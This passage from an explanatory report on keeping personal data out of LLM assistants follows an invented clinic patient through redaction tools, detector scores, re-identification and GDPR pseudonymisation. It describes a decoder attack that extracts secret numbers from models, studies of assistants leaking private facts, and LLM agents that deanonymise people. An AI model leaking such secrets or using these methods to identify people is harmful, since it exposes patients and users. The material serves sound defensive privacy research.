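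The attack on numbers needs a secret of known length and instructions that single out a value, since a general request to be discreet gives the model no particular number to avoid. The attacker also needs to know which model is in use and train a decoder for it, although decoders worked partly on other models. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast were the two models that resisted the attack at four digits or more. Surrounding the secret with other numbers can also help. When the secret was one line in a memory file full of them, exact recovery of two-digit secrets from Opus fell from 38% to 3%, though Gemini's rate stayed around 60%.

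An attacker who can write the requests can do much more harm than one who only reads routine replies. Fairoze and colleagues extracted complete US Social Security numbers from a personal agent this way.

They see no easy fix. If there are only a few possible secrets, developers could train a model to produce all of them equally often. But nobody can list every possible sentence about a patient's health, so it is unclear how to train a model to write as if it had never read one. For now, the clinic should keep any PIN the assistant doesn't need out of the prompt, where the attack could expose it, rather than rely on a strongly worded instruction to keep it secret.

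### What instructions and training do against accidents

Most people who receive messages from these assistants will never train a decoder, so the main risk with them is that an assistant says too much. Instructions do help with that. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 invented tasks in which an assistant has to send a message or publish a post after reading emails, files and stored memories. In one task, the user asks the assistant to tell a personnel director, in general terms only, why an employee is absent. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the employee was in a safehouse under police protection.

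The table gives the percentage of responses that leaked sensitive information and the percentage that left out information the task needed, each without and with a general instruction to protect privacy.

| Model | Leaked: without → with | Omitted: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% → 14.5% | 18.3% → 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% → 22.8% | 10.8% → 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.4% → 30.3% | 36.1% → 32.6% |
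| Qwen3-8B | 74.6% → 71.2% | 41.2% → 40.6% |
| Nemotron 4B | 56.1% → 52.9% | 53.4% → 53.2% |
| Nemotron 4B, trained for discretion | 28.6% → 17.8% | 51.2% → 55.5% |

Tamber and colleagues found that telling a model to keep data secret reduced leaks by 27% to 38% in the six commercial models they tested, but had little effect on leaks in the small open ones. The leak rates in their test are higher than a user should expect in ordinary work, because they kept only tasks on which other models had already leaked.

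The last row shows the effect of training. Tamber and colleagues collected judgments from 599 people, who compared pairs of responses, marked what each one leaked or omitted, and explained which they preferred. During training, the model wrote four responses to each task. A frozen copy of the same model, given the human judgments on that task, compared the responses in pairs, and those it preferred earned a higher reward. Very short responses lost points, so the model couldn't succeed by saying almost nothing.

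Training halved Nemotron's leaks without increasing its omissions, and adding the instruction reduced leaks further. Training with a reward that only checked for forbidden and required strings worked less well, leaving leaks at 38.3% and raising omissions to 61.5%. Even the best version of Nemotron avoided both leaks and omissions only about a third of the time. Each training run took up to two days on eight high-end processors, and the largest model trained had 8 billion parameters. The approach also depends on the judgment of the people who label the responses. Pairs of annotators agreed 78% of the time on whether a response leaked, and all were fluent in English.

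Other tests also show that an instruction helps some models more than others. *ToolMinimize* (2026) examined requests that assistants send to outside services such as calendars and maps, using 20 tasks and older models. An instruction with examples cut the share of requests containing unnecessary personal data from 81.5% to 36.0% for GPT-4o, but only from 81.0% to 76.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. Models also don't reliably follow privacy rules that users set themselves. *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* (2026) found that models often followed their defaults instead, sometimes revealing what the user wanted withheld and sometimes withholding what the user had allowed.

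Longer conversations increase the risk. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) had pairs of assistants work together on a task, each with its own user's memories. Leakage rose by up to three times when the conversation went from one turn to six. If Ms Halvorsen's assistant arranges her absence by talking to her manager's assistant, it has several chances to mention the psychiatrist.

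An instruction that prevents a third of accidental leaks is worth adding because it takes only one sentence, but its effect shrinks as the number of letters grows. If it lowers the chance of a private fact leaking into any one letter from 2% to 1.3%, the chance of at least one leak over 40 letters falls only from the 55% calculated earlier to 41%.

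## How are identifiers removed from a prompt, and what gets missed?

A model can't repeat a phone number that was never in its prompt, whatever an attacker asks. The builder of the clinic's assistant can therefore remove identifiers from the text before the model sees it, instead of telling the model to keep them secret. Software has to find each identifier, replace it and, in many cases, restore the real value in the finished reply. Finding them is the weak point, because any identifier the software misses still reaches the model.

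Suppose Ms Halvorsen writes to the clinic again: "Hello, Ines Halvorsen here, born 14 March 1979. The sertraline is helping, but I still wake at four and I'm tired when I drive the school bus. Can I go up to 100 mg? Please email ines.halvorsen@example.com or ring 555 0142. If I don't answer, tell my sister, Karin Moe. Thanks, Ines." The software should find six items: her full name, birth date, email address and phone number, her sister's name, and the "Ines" at the end.

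### Finding the identifiers

Fixed patterns can find identifiers with a regular format, such as an email address, which is a run of characters, an @ sign and a domain name. A pattern can also include neighbouring words. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses one that removes a date only after "DOB" or "Date of birth", so that the years of someone's past jobs are kept. It would miss Ms Halvorsen's birth date until the clinic added "born" to the pattern. For card numbers, *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes software that also checks whether the digits satisfy the arithmetic rule that real card numbers follow, which excludes most serial numbers of the same length.

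The clinic also knows who is writing because Ms Halvorsen has logged in. Yashwant and colleagues take the user's name from the service's records and search the text for the full name and each part of it, ignoring capitalization. This search is fast and finds the "Ines" at the end, but it can't find Karin Moe.

The sister's name follows no fixed pattern, and the clinic may have no record of her, so finding it takes a model trained on text in which people have marked the names. The model labels each word as part of a person's name, a place, an organisation or none of these, partly from the words around it, and "my sister" is a strong clue. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, combines such a model with patterns. The model also makes mistakes that a pattern would not. In descriptions of warehouse work, Yashwant and colleagues found that it labelled the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person, so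 they added a list of words to ignore.

The methods can mark overlapping text. Here the lookup finds "ines" and "halvorsen" inside the email address, while a pattern finds the whole address. The software keeps the longer match.

### What to put in their place

The simplest method is to delete the identifier, but this leaves text that is hard to read, such as "tell my sister, . Thanks", and that doesn't show the model whether two gaps refer to the same person. The table shows the alternatives.

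| Original | Label | Surrogate | Broader category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines Halvorsen | [PERSON_1] | Clara Nystrom | a patient |
| 14 March 1979 | [DATE_1] | 2 August 1981 | in her late forties |
| ines.halvorsen@example.com | [EMAIL_1] | c.nystrom@example.org | an email address |
| 555 0142 | [PHONE_1] | 555 0186 | a phone number |
| Karin Moe | [PERSON_2] | Ruth Aldane | a relative |
| Ines | [PERSON_3] | Clara | a patient |

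With labels, the message ends: "Please email [EMAIL_1] or ring [PHONE_1]. If I don't answer, tell my sister, [PERSON_2]. Thanks, [PERSON_3]." The numbers let the model distinguish the two women. But Yashwant and colleagues' software gives the same label only to identical text, so "Ines Halvorsen" and "Ines" get different labels, and the model may treat the signature as a third person's.

Surrogates read more naturally but take more work. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll, 2026) describes a system that takes invented names from lists and encrypts the digits of a phone number into other digits, leaving the spaces and dashes unchanged. Dates need a different method because only 73,049 of the 100 million possible eight-digit strings are real dates between 1900 and 2099. The system numbers these dates and encrypts a date's position in the list.

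The system can move every date in a document by the same number of days, which preserves the intervals between them. If it changed each date separately, a prescription from two weeks ago might end up thirty years away from the message about it. Moving the dates together could still put next week's appointment in the past, so one version also moves the current date given in the prompt.

Replacing a detail with a broader category, such as an exact age with an approximate one, keeps only the part that matters. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) includes this option to keep text useful, but reports that it does not control how far identifiers are exposed.

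### Restoring the real values

Suppose the model answers: "Dear [PERSON_1], please don't change your dose until we have spoken. A nurse will ring you on [PHONE_1] this afternoon." The company that runs the model sees these labels instead of the real name and number. The clinic's software has kept a restoration table that links each label to its original, so it can put both back before anyone sends the reply.

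Anyone who has the table can undo the replacement. The software in *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the table in memory for a single request and then discards it. If the program crashes, it can't restore that reply, but Agyemang and colleagues consider this better than leaving the table on a disk. Jathanna's software has to support longer conversations, so it stores an encrypted table for each one. It also keeps two copies of the conversation, one with real values for the user and one with surrogates for the model, so that the restored names don't go back to the model with the next message.

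The model may not reproduce a label exactly. *PromptGraph* (2026) describes software that restores a label only if it matches an entry in the table and passes further checks. If the model has rewritten or invented a label, the software leaves it unchanged.

Surrogates are harder to restore, since a model may shorten "Clara Nystrom" to "Clara". Jathanna's software searches for the whole surrogate, then for its parts, then for similar spellings. It searches for the parts only when the whole is missing, because once it has restored "Ashley Wise", searching for "Ashley" could wrongly change "Ashley County". If restoration fails, a nurse will probably notice "Dear [PERSON_1]", but a letter that begins "Dear Ms Nystrom" looks like it is for another patient.

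Restoration can also cause the leak that redaction was meant to prevent. Suppose the builder redacts Ms Halvorsen's old message, keeps it as a demonstration, and the model copies "[PERSON_1]" from it into the greeting of a reply to Peter Lund. If the restoration table still links that label to Ms Halvorsen, the software will put her name in Lund's reply. If the table covers only Lund's message and numbers its labels from one, "[PERSON_1]" stands for Lund and the greeting is correct. Demonstrations should therefore have no restoration table of their own.

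### How one miss spoils a document

Three numbers describe how well a detector works. Let TP be the number of identifiers it finds, FP the number of harmless items it wrongly marks, and FN the number of identifiers it misses. Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the software finds four of the six identifiers in Ms Halvorsen's message, misses "Karin Moe" and the final "Ines", and marks "sertraline" as a person's name. Its precision is 4/5, or 80%, its recall is 4/6, or 67%, and its F1 is 73%. F1 weights the two kinds of error equally, but the missed names expose people, while removing the drug's name makes the question impossible to answer.

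Recall counts identifiers, but the clinic cares about whole documents. If a document has n identifiers and the software finds each one with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that it finds them all is

rⁿ.

Sadani and Kumar tested their substitution tool on synthetic forms with about 6.6 personal values each. At that density, 90% recall would remove every identifier from only about 50% of documents, and 99% recall from about 94%. In a store of 5,000 such documents, 99% recall would still leave at least one identifier in about 320. A long hospital letter with 24 identifiers would have a 79% chance of being fully cleaned at 99% recall and an 8% chance at 90%.

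Errors in removing identifiers are rarely independent. Yashwant and colleagues compared four designs on 100 invented résumés, each with nine identifiers to remove. All four designs looked up the résumé owner's name.

| Design | Identifiers caught | Median time per résumé |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 88.9% | 0.2 ms |
| Presidio, with three added patterns | 100% | 37.6 ms |
| Presidio for names, patterns for the rest | 100% | 30.2 ms |
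| Name model without Presidio, patterns for the rest | 100% | 13.5 ms |

At 88.9% recall, the formula predicts that about 35% of the résumés would be clean. None were, because each résumé named one referee and the patterns missed every referee. Clustered errors can also leave more documents clean than the formula predicts, for instance if a detector fails mainly on a few documents with an unusual layout.

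The result clearly shows why patterns are not enough, since Karin Moe is in the same position as the referees. Speed is not a good reason to rely on them either, because even Presidio added less than half a percent to the time of a model call that took about nine seconds. The perfect scores are much weaker evidence, because all the résumés followed one short layout, the owners' names came from ten first names and ten surnames, and there were only five referees. Yashwant and colleagues expect every design to miss some identifiers in real text.

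### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released a free detector called Privacy Filter. According to the *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (OpenAI, 2026), it began as a model that generates text. OpenAI replaced the final layer so that the model labels each token instead of predicting the next one, and let it read the words on both sides of the token. Each of the eight categories of identifier has four labels, for the beginning, middle and end of an identifier and for an identifier that is a single token long. One more label marks ordinary text, for a total of 33. A final step chooses the most probable valid sequence of labels, so a name can't have an end label without a beginning label before it.

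The eight categories are private individuals' names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses and dates, plus account numbers and secrets such as passwords. All six identifiers in Ms Halvorsen's message fit one of these categories, but her job and her drug fit none. The model has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million at a time, so it runs on a laptop. The clinic could therefore redact messages without sending them to another company.

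On PII-Masking-300k, a large collection of invented text in six languages, OpenAI measured an F1 of 96% for the filter, or 97.4% after correcting the collection's labels. A language model reviewed items that the filter had marked but the collection had not, and classified about 10,000 of them as missing labels. People checked 100 of these decisions and agreed with all of them. OpenAI tried a similar review of the identifiers the filter had apparently missed, but people agreed with the reviewing model only 85% of the time, so OpenAI left those labels unchanged. The correction therefore raised precision from 94.0% to 96.8% but hardly changed recall, which was already 98%.

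OpenAI says in its announcement that the filter is not an anonymization tool and recommends human review for medical, legal and financial text. The model card adds that the filter may miss uncommon names, initials and names that follow regional conventions. The filter also relies on surrounding text. It found 92% of phone numbers when a phrase such as "this is my home landline number" came before them, but only 32% when the number stood alone. If a nurse asks Ms Halvorsen for her number and she replies only "555 0142", the filter may miss it.

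Sadani and Kumar measured a much lower F1 of 0.587, with 61.9% precision and 62.7% recall, on 100 invented payslips, bank statements and similar forms that come with the filter. Non-English addresses caused the most misses, and dates made up 44.5% of the false alarms. They then ran their substitution tool on 100 forms of the same kind, replacing what the filter found with labels, random surrogates, or surrogates partly written by a language model. In all three cases, 24.9% of the true values, or about 1.6 per form, remained word for word. The rate was the same because all three methods relied on the same detector.

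### Why the scores differ so much

Both results can be right. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) tests the filter on 32 collections, and *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tests it on 1,000 invented records in 25 languages. The table compares some of their F1 scores with OpenAI's.

| Test text | What counts as a match | Privacy Filter | Presidio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's main test, corrected | Each token | 0.974 | not tested |
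| Similar text from the same publisher | Exact start and end | 0.855 | 0.431 |
| Medical questions | Exact start and end | 0.464 | 0.273 |
| Records in 25 languages | Any overlap | 0.512 | 0.195 |
| The same records | Exact start and end | 0.171 | 0.145 |

The last two rows score the same output, so two thirds of the filter's score depends on how a match is defined. Sadani and Kumar noticed that the filter sometimes marks the space before a name, which is harmless but counts as an error in a strict test. Marking only half of an address also counts as an error, and this can matter because the other half stays in the text.

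Tests also differ in what they count as personal information. The filter has eight categories, while Vats and colleagues look for 51 types, including religion, which the filter was not built to detect. *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) merged ten collections with 48 types, and none of eight published detectors scored above 0.14. The labels for the medical questions in the table are too narrow. They cover only the person asking, so a detector loses points for marking a sister's name, even though the clinic would want it marked.

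Some labels are doubtful. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) relabelled two popular collections under one set of definitions. In five categories of one collection, between 59% and 86% of all positive examples were positive only under the old labels. The code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" was originally labelled a passport number, although nothing in the sentence indicates a passport. A language model produced the new labels, which are also debatable. Two other models agreed with them in about 70% of the disputed cases they reviewed.

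So the clinic can't assume a published score applies to its own messages. It needs to mark the identifiers in a sample of them and count how many the detector misses. The sample has to be fairly large, because a detector that misses 1% of identifiers still has about a 5% chance of finding all of the first 300. At 6.6 identifiers per message, that is roughly 45 messages.

Further training on such a sample may help. OpenAI raised the filter's token F1 on the medical and legal collection from 0.545 to 0.962 with a tenth of the training examples. But a different model that Uppala trained on all the training examples in the medical part reached only 0.477, even though any overlap with a labelled identifier counted as a match.

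Large language models are better at detecting difficult cases. Vats and colleagues found that Presidio detected 7% of the most sensitive items, such as health information and birth dates, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 77%. For partial mentions, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number, Presidio detected 2% and Claude 84%. But redacting the messages with a model on an outside company's servers would send that company the data the clinic is trying to withhold.

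### Eight ways to protect a request

Redaction is only one way to keep identifiers from an outside company. In *LLM-Redactor*, Agyemang and colleagues list eight techniques:

- answering on a local model
- replacing identifiers with labels
- having a local model rephrase the request
- randomly swapping words
- running the outside model in sealed hardware
- splitting the model between two machines
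- computing on encrypted text
- dividing the text among servers that don't cooperate

They fully tested the first four, which run on ordinary computers, on 1,300 invented prompts. The others were partial or simulated demonstrations.

In the 500 prompts with ordinary personal details, pattern matching alone left 81% of the identifiers wholly or partly in the outgoing text. Adding a model that detects names reduced this to 15%, and also rephrasing the prompts reduced it to 14%. Randomly swapping words didn't help. Redacting prompts and answering them locally where possible left 1.2%, and combining redaction, local answering and rephrasing left 0.6%.

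The last two figures look better than those of any detector in this section, mostly because a small local model answered 94% of the prompts, so their text never left the computer. These prompts came from simple templates, and harder requests would go to the outside model more often. Agyemang and colleagues did not test how good the local model's answers were.

The results by type are more useful to the clinic. Redaction with the name model left no email addresses or phone numbers, but it left 12% of people's names and 26% of organisations' names. At first it also missed 80% of employee numbers, which followed an invented format. Adding one pattern reduced that to zero. The clinic would need to add a pattern for its patient numbers too.

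### What redaction costs the answer

Agyemang and colleagues also had a small language model answer the original and redacted versions of some prompts, and had a judge model pick the better answer. The judge picked the answer to the original for 78% of 50 prompts with personal details and 80% of 50 with passwords and keys. A judge from another model family picked it for 75% of 20 prompts. If redaction made no difference, these figures should have been about 50%.

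These results show that labels make answers worse, but not by how much, because the judge only picked a winner. An answer could lose just for being addressed to a label, and Agyemang and colleagues do not report restoring the real values before judging. Both models were small, with three or four billion parameters, and a stronger model might handle labels better.

Jathanna argues that surrogates avoid most of the damage because the sentence still reads normally. On 1,123 invented queries, a standard measure of similarity in meaning scored the versions with surrogates at 94.9% against the originals, and Presidio's versions with labels at 81.6%. But the measure compares the queries, not the answers a model gives to them. "Ashley Wise" is more like "Sarah Mitchell" than "[PERSON]" is, so surrogates would score higher even if a model answered both versions equally well.

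Jathanna also asked a language model to guess the originals. It recovered three of 196 values behind labels and none behind surrogates, a difference small enough to be chance. A stronger reason to prefer surrogates is that they help hide any real names that were missed. An overlooked "Karin Moe" is obviously real in a message full of labels, but a reader can't tell it apart from invented names.

Replacing names with labels is most harmful when another model will be trained on the text. Sadani and Kumar trained name detectors on 400 documents and tested them on unaltered ones. The detector trained on the original text had an F1 of 0.960, and the one trained on text with random surrogates had 0.656. The one trained on text with labels scored zero because it had learned to recognise only the labels.

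Replacing identifiers with labels can have almost no effect on how well a model sorts text. In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) tested small models that predict whether a case before the European Court of Human Rights involved a violation. The documents contained an average of 86 names, dates and similar items. The best model scored 0.86 both with the original items and with labels. An assistant that sorts messages into "urgent" and "routine" has a similar task and probably doesn't need the patients' names either.

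### When the task needs the detail

In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested which details matter for which tasks. They took 384 prompts with five sensitive statements each and removed one statement at a time. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer the prompts with and without the statement, then scored the answers with a model trained to predict which ones people prefer. The sensitive statements included details about health, money and relationships as well as identifiers.

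When the user wanted a specific task done, removing a fact about their relationships lowered the score by 14.25 points on that model's own scale. Removing a health fact from such a request raised the score by 0.19 points. But in personal conversations, where the user wanted sympathy or advice, removing the health fact lowered it by 5.78 points. Whether a kind of detail is essential or distracting can therefore depend on the request. The 42 combinations of task and detail had only about 46 statements each on average, so the most extreme figures may come from very few prompts.

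They also compared removing a detail with inventing a substitute. For health facts in specific tasks, removal scored 14.04 points higher, because the model worked from the false fact when given a substitute. In personal conversations, substitutes scored 1.64 points higher, because they gave the model something to respond to. Substitutes are thus safe for details that the model only has to repeat, such as a name, but risky for details it has to reason about.

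Some answers depend on the user's real location. If Ms Halvorsen asks which pharmacies near her home are open, replacing her town with an invented one would make the answer useless. For such requests, Jathanna's software keeps the street and changes the house number by two to eight, unless the message mentions a sensitive subject such as HIV or domestic violence.

Liu and colleagues trained a small local model to decide whether to keep, remove or replace each detail according to the task. When set to favour useful answers, it produced results at least as good as the original in 86.8% of 200 test prompts. It still left 40.5% of the sensitive statements in the text when set to favour privacy. That is too many for a clinic to rely on the model, though the task needed some of those details.

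For Ms Halvorsen's question about her dose, the model needs the drug, both doses, the poor sleep and the fact that she drives. It doesn't need her name, email address or phone number, so the software can replace those with labels and restore them in the reply. "My sister, [PERSON_2]" keeps the relationship without the name. Ms Halvorsen's birth date matters only as an age, so "in her late forties" will do, and "the school bus" could become "for work". The drug's name has to stay. If the software replaced sertraline with a blood pressure tablet, the model might give sound advice about the wrong medicine, and restoring the name "sertraline" afterwards would make that advice look as if it was meant for her.

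## Can people still be identified once their names are gone?

Suppose the clinic's software replaces every name, birth date, email address and phone number in its letters with a label. One hospital letter now begins: "[PERSON_1], aged 47, drives a school bus in Ostley. She has Addison's disease." (Addison's is a rare illness in which the adrenal glands make too few hormones.) The letter contains no direct identifiers, but a reader can combine the remaining details to work out that it is about Ms Halvorsen.

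### From a whole region to one driver

The table counts the people who still fit the letter as each detail is added. All the figures are invented.

| Detail added | People who still fit |
|---|---|
| Lives in the region the hospital serves | 200,000 |
| Lives in Ostley | 8,000 |
| Is a woman aged 47 | 50 |
| Drives a school bus | 2 |
| Has Addison's disease | 1 |

A reader may not need every row to identify her. If nobody else in Ostley has Addison's disease, anyone who knows she has it can recognize her from the town and the illness. Her manager doesn't know she has it, but only two drivers match the job, town and age, and he remembers which of them took time off for hospital appointments. He can tell that the letter is hers and so learns her diagnosis.

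People could be identified without their names before language models existed. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Sweeney's finding that a zip code, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of people in the United States. It also cites Narayanan and Shmatikov, who matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on a film website. Both results relied on data already arranged in columns. With ordinary prose, a skilled person had to read each text for clues, which was too expensive to do for thousands of people.

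### What a model infers from ordinary text

Language models can cheaply infer personal facts from text. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive study of how well they do this. In one example, someone complains about always getting stuck at a junction waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where hook turns are common.

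The researchers collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and labelled eight kinds of personal facts by hand, including age, location, occupation and income. GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of the labels they were reasonably certain about, and its first three guesses included 95.2% of them. Nobody checked the labels with the Reddit users, so these figures measure agreement with human readers, who may sometimes have been wrong. GPT-4 did the work for about a hundredth of what the human labelling cost and in about a 240th of the time.

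Staab and colleagues then ran the comments through a commercial Microsoft tool set to remove places, ages, dates, organisations and similar details. GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% for the facts that were easiest to find, but only from 77.9% to 64.2% for facts that human readers had to reason out. Such a tool would delete "Ostley" from a message but might leave a remark about the ferry that makes the school bus late.

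### From a description to a name

Lermen and colleagues tested whether a model could identify people after their names were removed. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, they gave a description of each user to an agent, a model that can search the web by itself. The agent correctly named 226 users (67%), named the wrong person for 25, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

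They also built a system for searching large numbers of accounts. A model summarises what each account reveals about its owner, and software turns the summaries into vectors and finds the 100 closest candidates. Another model picks the most likely candidate, or none, and a stronger model checks the choice and gives a confidence score. The system guesses only if the score is high enough.

Lermen and colleagues gave this system 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the threshold set so that 99% of its guesses were right, it found the correct account for 45.1% of the profiles, compared with 0.1% for a version of the Netflix method. A larger pool of candidates offered little protection, since going from 1,000 to 89,000 lowered the success rate only from 68% to about 55% when one in ten guesses was allowed to be wrong.

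These people had published the link between their accounts, so they may have been less careful than someone trying to stay anonymous. They had also posted plenty of text. In another experiment, on matching people across film forums, the success rate was 3.1% for those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more. One message from Ms Halvorsen gives far fewer clues than a long-running account, but a year of conversations with her assistant might give as many.

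An attacker also needs something to match the text against. Anthropic had published 125 partly redacted interviews with scientists, and the agent tried to identify 33 who had talked about their past research. It seems to have identified nine, though Lermen and colleagues had to judge the matches by hand. Few patients publish their medical histories the way scientists publish their research. Lermen and colleagues also cite earlier research in which even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions.

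### Matching a record to a few known facts

Someone who already knows a patient can look for their record without searching the web. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) simulated this kind of attack on cleaned collections of real ChatGPT conversations and patient descriptions from US medical licensing exams. To represent what the attacker knew, they picked three facts at random from each record and reworded them. Software then searched for the cleaned record that best matched those facts, and a language model scored how much of the original information that record revealed.

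Microsoft's tool for removing identifiers left 74% of the information in the patient descriptions available by this measure, but the attacker got only 85% from the uncleaned text. Much of what remained was medical content that the tool was never meant to remove. The search results are easier to interpret. The attacker found the right patient description 92% of the time before cleaning and 79% after. For the conversations, the rate fell from 97% to 82%.

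### Blurring the details

The clinic could make the details less specific. If the letter about Ms Halvorsen says "a woman in her late forties" and leaves out her job and town, it fits about 5,000 people in the invented region. But if the letter still mentions her Addison's disease and only two of those women have it, she must be one of those two.

The clinic therefore has to look for rare combinations as well as specific details. Changing the illness to "a hormone disorder" might bring the number back up to 150. If the letter is in the prompt only to show the model how to write, the clinic can leave out the illness altogether. K-anonymity, a rule for tables, requires every combination of identifying details to fit at least k people. Xin and colleagues explain that this rule is hard to apply to prose because the same fact can be worded in many ways. The clinic would also need to know how many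 people fit each description, which it usually doesn't.

Another remedy is adversarial rewriting, in which one model tries to infer facts about the subject and another rewrites the text to prevent this. Xin and colleagues tested a version in which GPT-4o did both jobs for three rounds. They also tested a method that detects personal details and replaces them with more general wording. The table shows the results for the patient descriptions. They measured the loss of content by having a small language model answer the exam questions using the cleaned descriptions.

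| Treatment | Right record found | Information still available | Exam questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 85% | 69% |
| Removing identifiers | 79% | 74% | 67% |
| Generalising details | 55% | 45% | 62% |
| Adversarial rewriting | 54% | 47% | 62% |
| Removing the whole description | not applicable | not applicable | 44% |

Generalising and adversarial rewriting protected the patients much better than removing identifiers, but the attacker still found more than half of the records. Both methods also made the text less coherent and less useful to the model. The model answered 44% of the questions correctly with no description, and the full description raised that by 25 percentage points. Each method lost seven of those 25 points.

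On the ChatGPT conversations, adversarial rewriting reduced the attacker's success rate from 97% to 65%, while generalising reduced it only to 82%, no better than removing identifiers. Rewriting also preserved the mix of topics about as well as leaving the conversations untreated, though this is a much less demanding test than a medical question.

The rewriting model protected only the eight kinds of fact it was told to look for, such as age, sex and occupation. An attacker who knew the first three facts in a patient description, which often included age and sex, found the right record 39% of the time. An attacker who knew the last three, such as laboratory results, found it 64% of the time. The clinic would have to add illnesses to the list, but then the rewriting could remove what a patient is asking about.

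### Joining details from separate conversations

Cleaning each text separately misses details that reveal something only when combined across texts. Suppose Ms Halvorsen asks her personal assistant to note an appointment on 9 June. In another conversation, she mentions that she booked it under the code K4. Later she pastes in a public directory, which lists K4 as a clinic's counselling programme. She has never told the assistant that she is going to counselling, but when she asks it to write to a colleague about swapping shifts on 9 June, it may give counselling as the reason.

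*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemJoin, a test with 288 invented cases. In each case, four or five conversations together link a person to a sensitive service or attribute, a place and a date. Three language models checked that no single conversation established this link. Six memory systems then stored the conversations, and a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, used what they retrieved to do an ordinary task that didn't require the link. The model was told not to volunteer unnecessary private facts.

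The model did each task three times, and Yang and colleagues counted a disclosure if at least two of the three answers gave the service, place and date and linked them to the right person. This happened in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system. The model disclosed the secret in 22.9% of cases when it had the full conversations in its context, and never when it had no history. Some memory systems leaked less partly because they had failed to store or retrieve all the details.

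Yang and colleagues also ran the test on other models with 3 to 31 billion parameters, and every one disclosed secrets with every memory system, at rates from 0.7% to 20.1%. They did not test the much stronger models behind leading commercial assistants, and they used language models to grade the answers. The count leaves out answers that revealed the counselling but not the place or date, so it may understate how often the models disclosed personal information.

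Disclosure also depended on the connections between records. Yang and colleagues replaced names and codes that appeared in several records with a different label each time. In the 207 cases where the service, place and date were all still visible, disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with the memory system A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% with MemGPT. If the clinic's software gives Ms Halvorsen the same label in every document, that label connects her records just as her name did. Using a new label in each document breaks the connection, but it also stops the assistant from combining her records when a doctor needs it to.

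The table compares several remedies on A-Mem.

| Remedy | Cases with a disclosure | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 20.2% |
| Stronger privacy instruction | 13.2% | 20.2% |
| Masking or generalising details | 0% | 5.2% |
| Different labels across records | 5.6% | 19.2% |
| Retrieving only one memory | 0% | 13.2% |
| Filtering the finished answer | 0% | 27.8% |

Masking and generalising stopped the disclosures but made the assistant nearly useless. Different labels reduced task completion only slightly, though the model refused all or part of the request about twice as often. Filtering looks best, but its higher completion rate comes mainly from tasks that counted as complete only if the answer left out unrelated personal information. The filter was also told what each task allowed it to reveal, and a real assistant would need a way to find that out.

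### Pseudonymous and anonymous data in law

Under the EU's GDPR, data is pseudonymous if linking it to a particular person requires additional information that the holder keeps separately, such as the clinic's restoration table. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, which no longer relates to an identifiable person.

In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains that the SRB replaced their names with random codes that only it could link back to them. The SRB then sent some of the comments to the advisory firm Deloitte. Several people complained that they had not been told, and the European Data Protection Supervisor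 (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB had broken the rules.

The Court of Justice of the EU held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone. If pseudonymisation effectively prevents a recipient from identifying people, the data may not be personal for that recipient. In this case, the Single Resolution Board (SRB) had collected people's comments and passed them to Deloitte in pseudonymised form. The SRB's duty to inform people arose when it collected their comments and depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them, so it had to tell them about the transfer even if Deloitte could not identify them. The court sent the case back to the lower court. The ruling interprets the regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes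 that the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation identically.

Like the SRB, the clinic can restore the names it removed, so a letter that calls Ms Halvorsen "[PERSON_1]" is still personal data for the clinic. Whether it is personal data for the company that runs the language model depends on the rest of the text. A question about taking tablets with food might be anonymous to the company, but a letter about a 47-year-old school bus driver in Ostley with Addison's disease probably isn't. The court did not consider language models, but an agent that can identify some people for a few dollars makes it harder to argue that nobody is likely to try. Either way, the clinic should tell patients that it sends their messages to the company.

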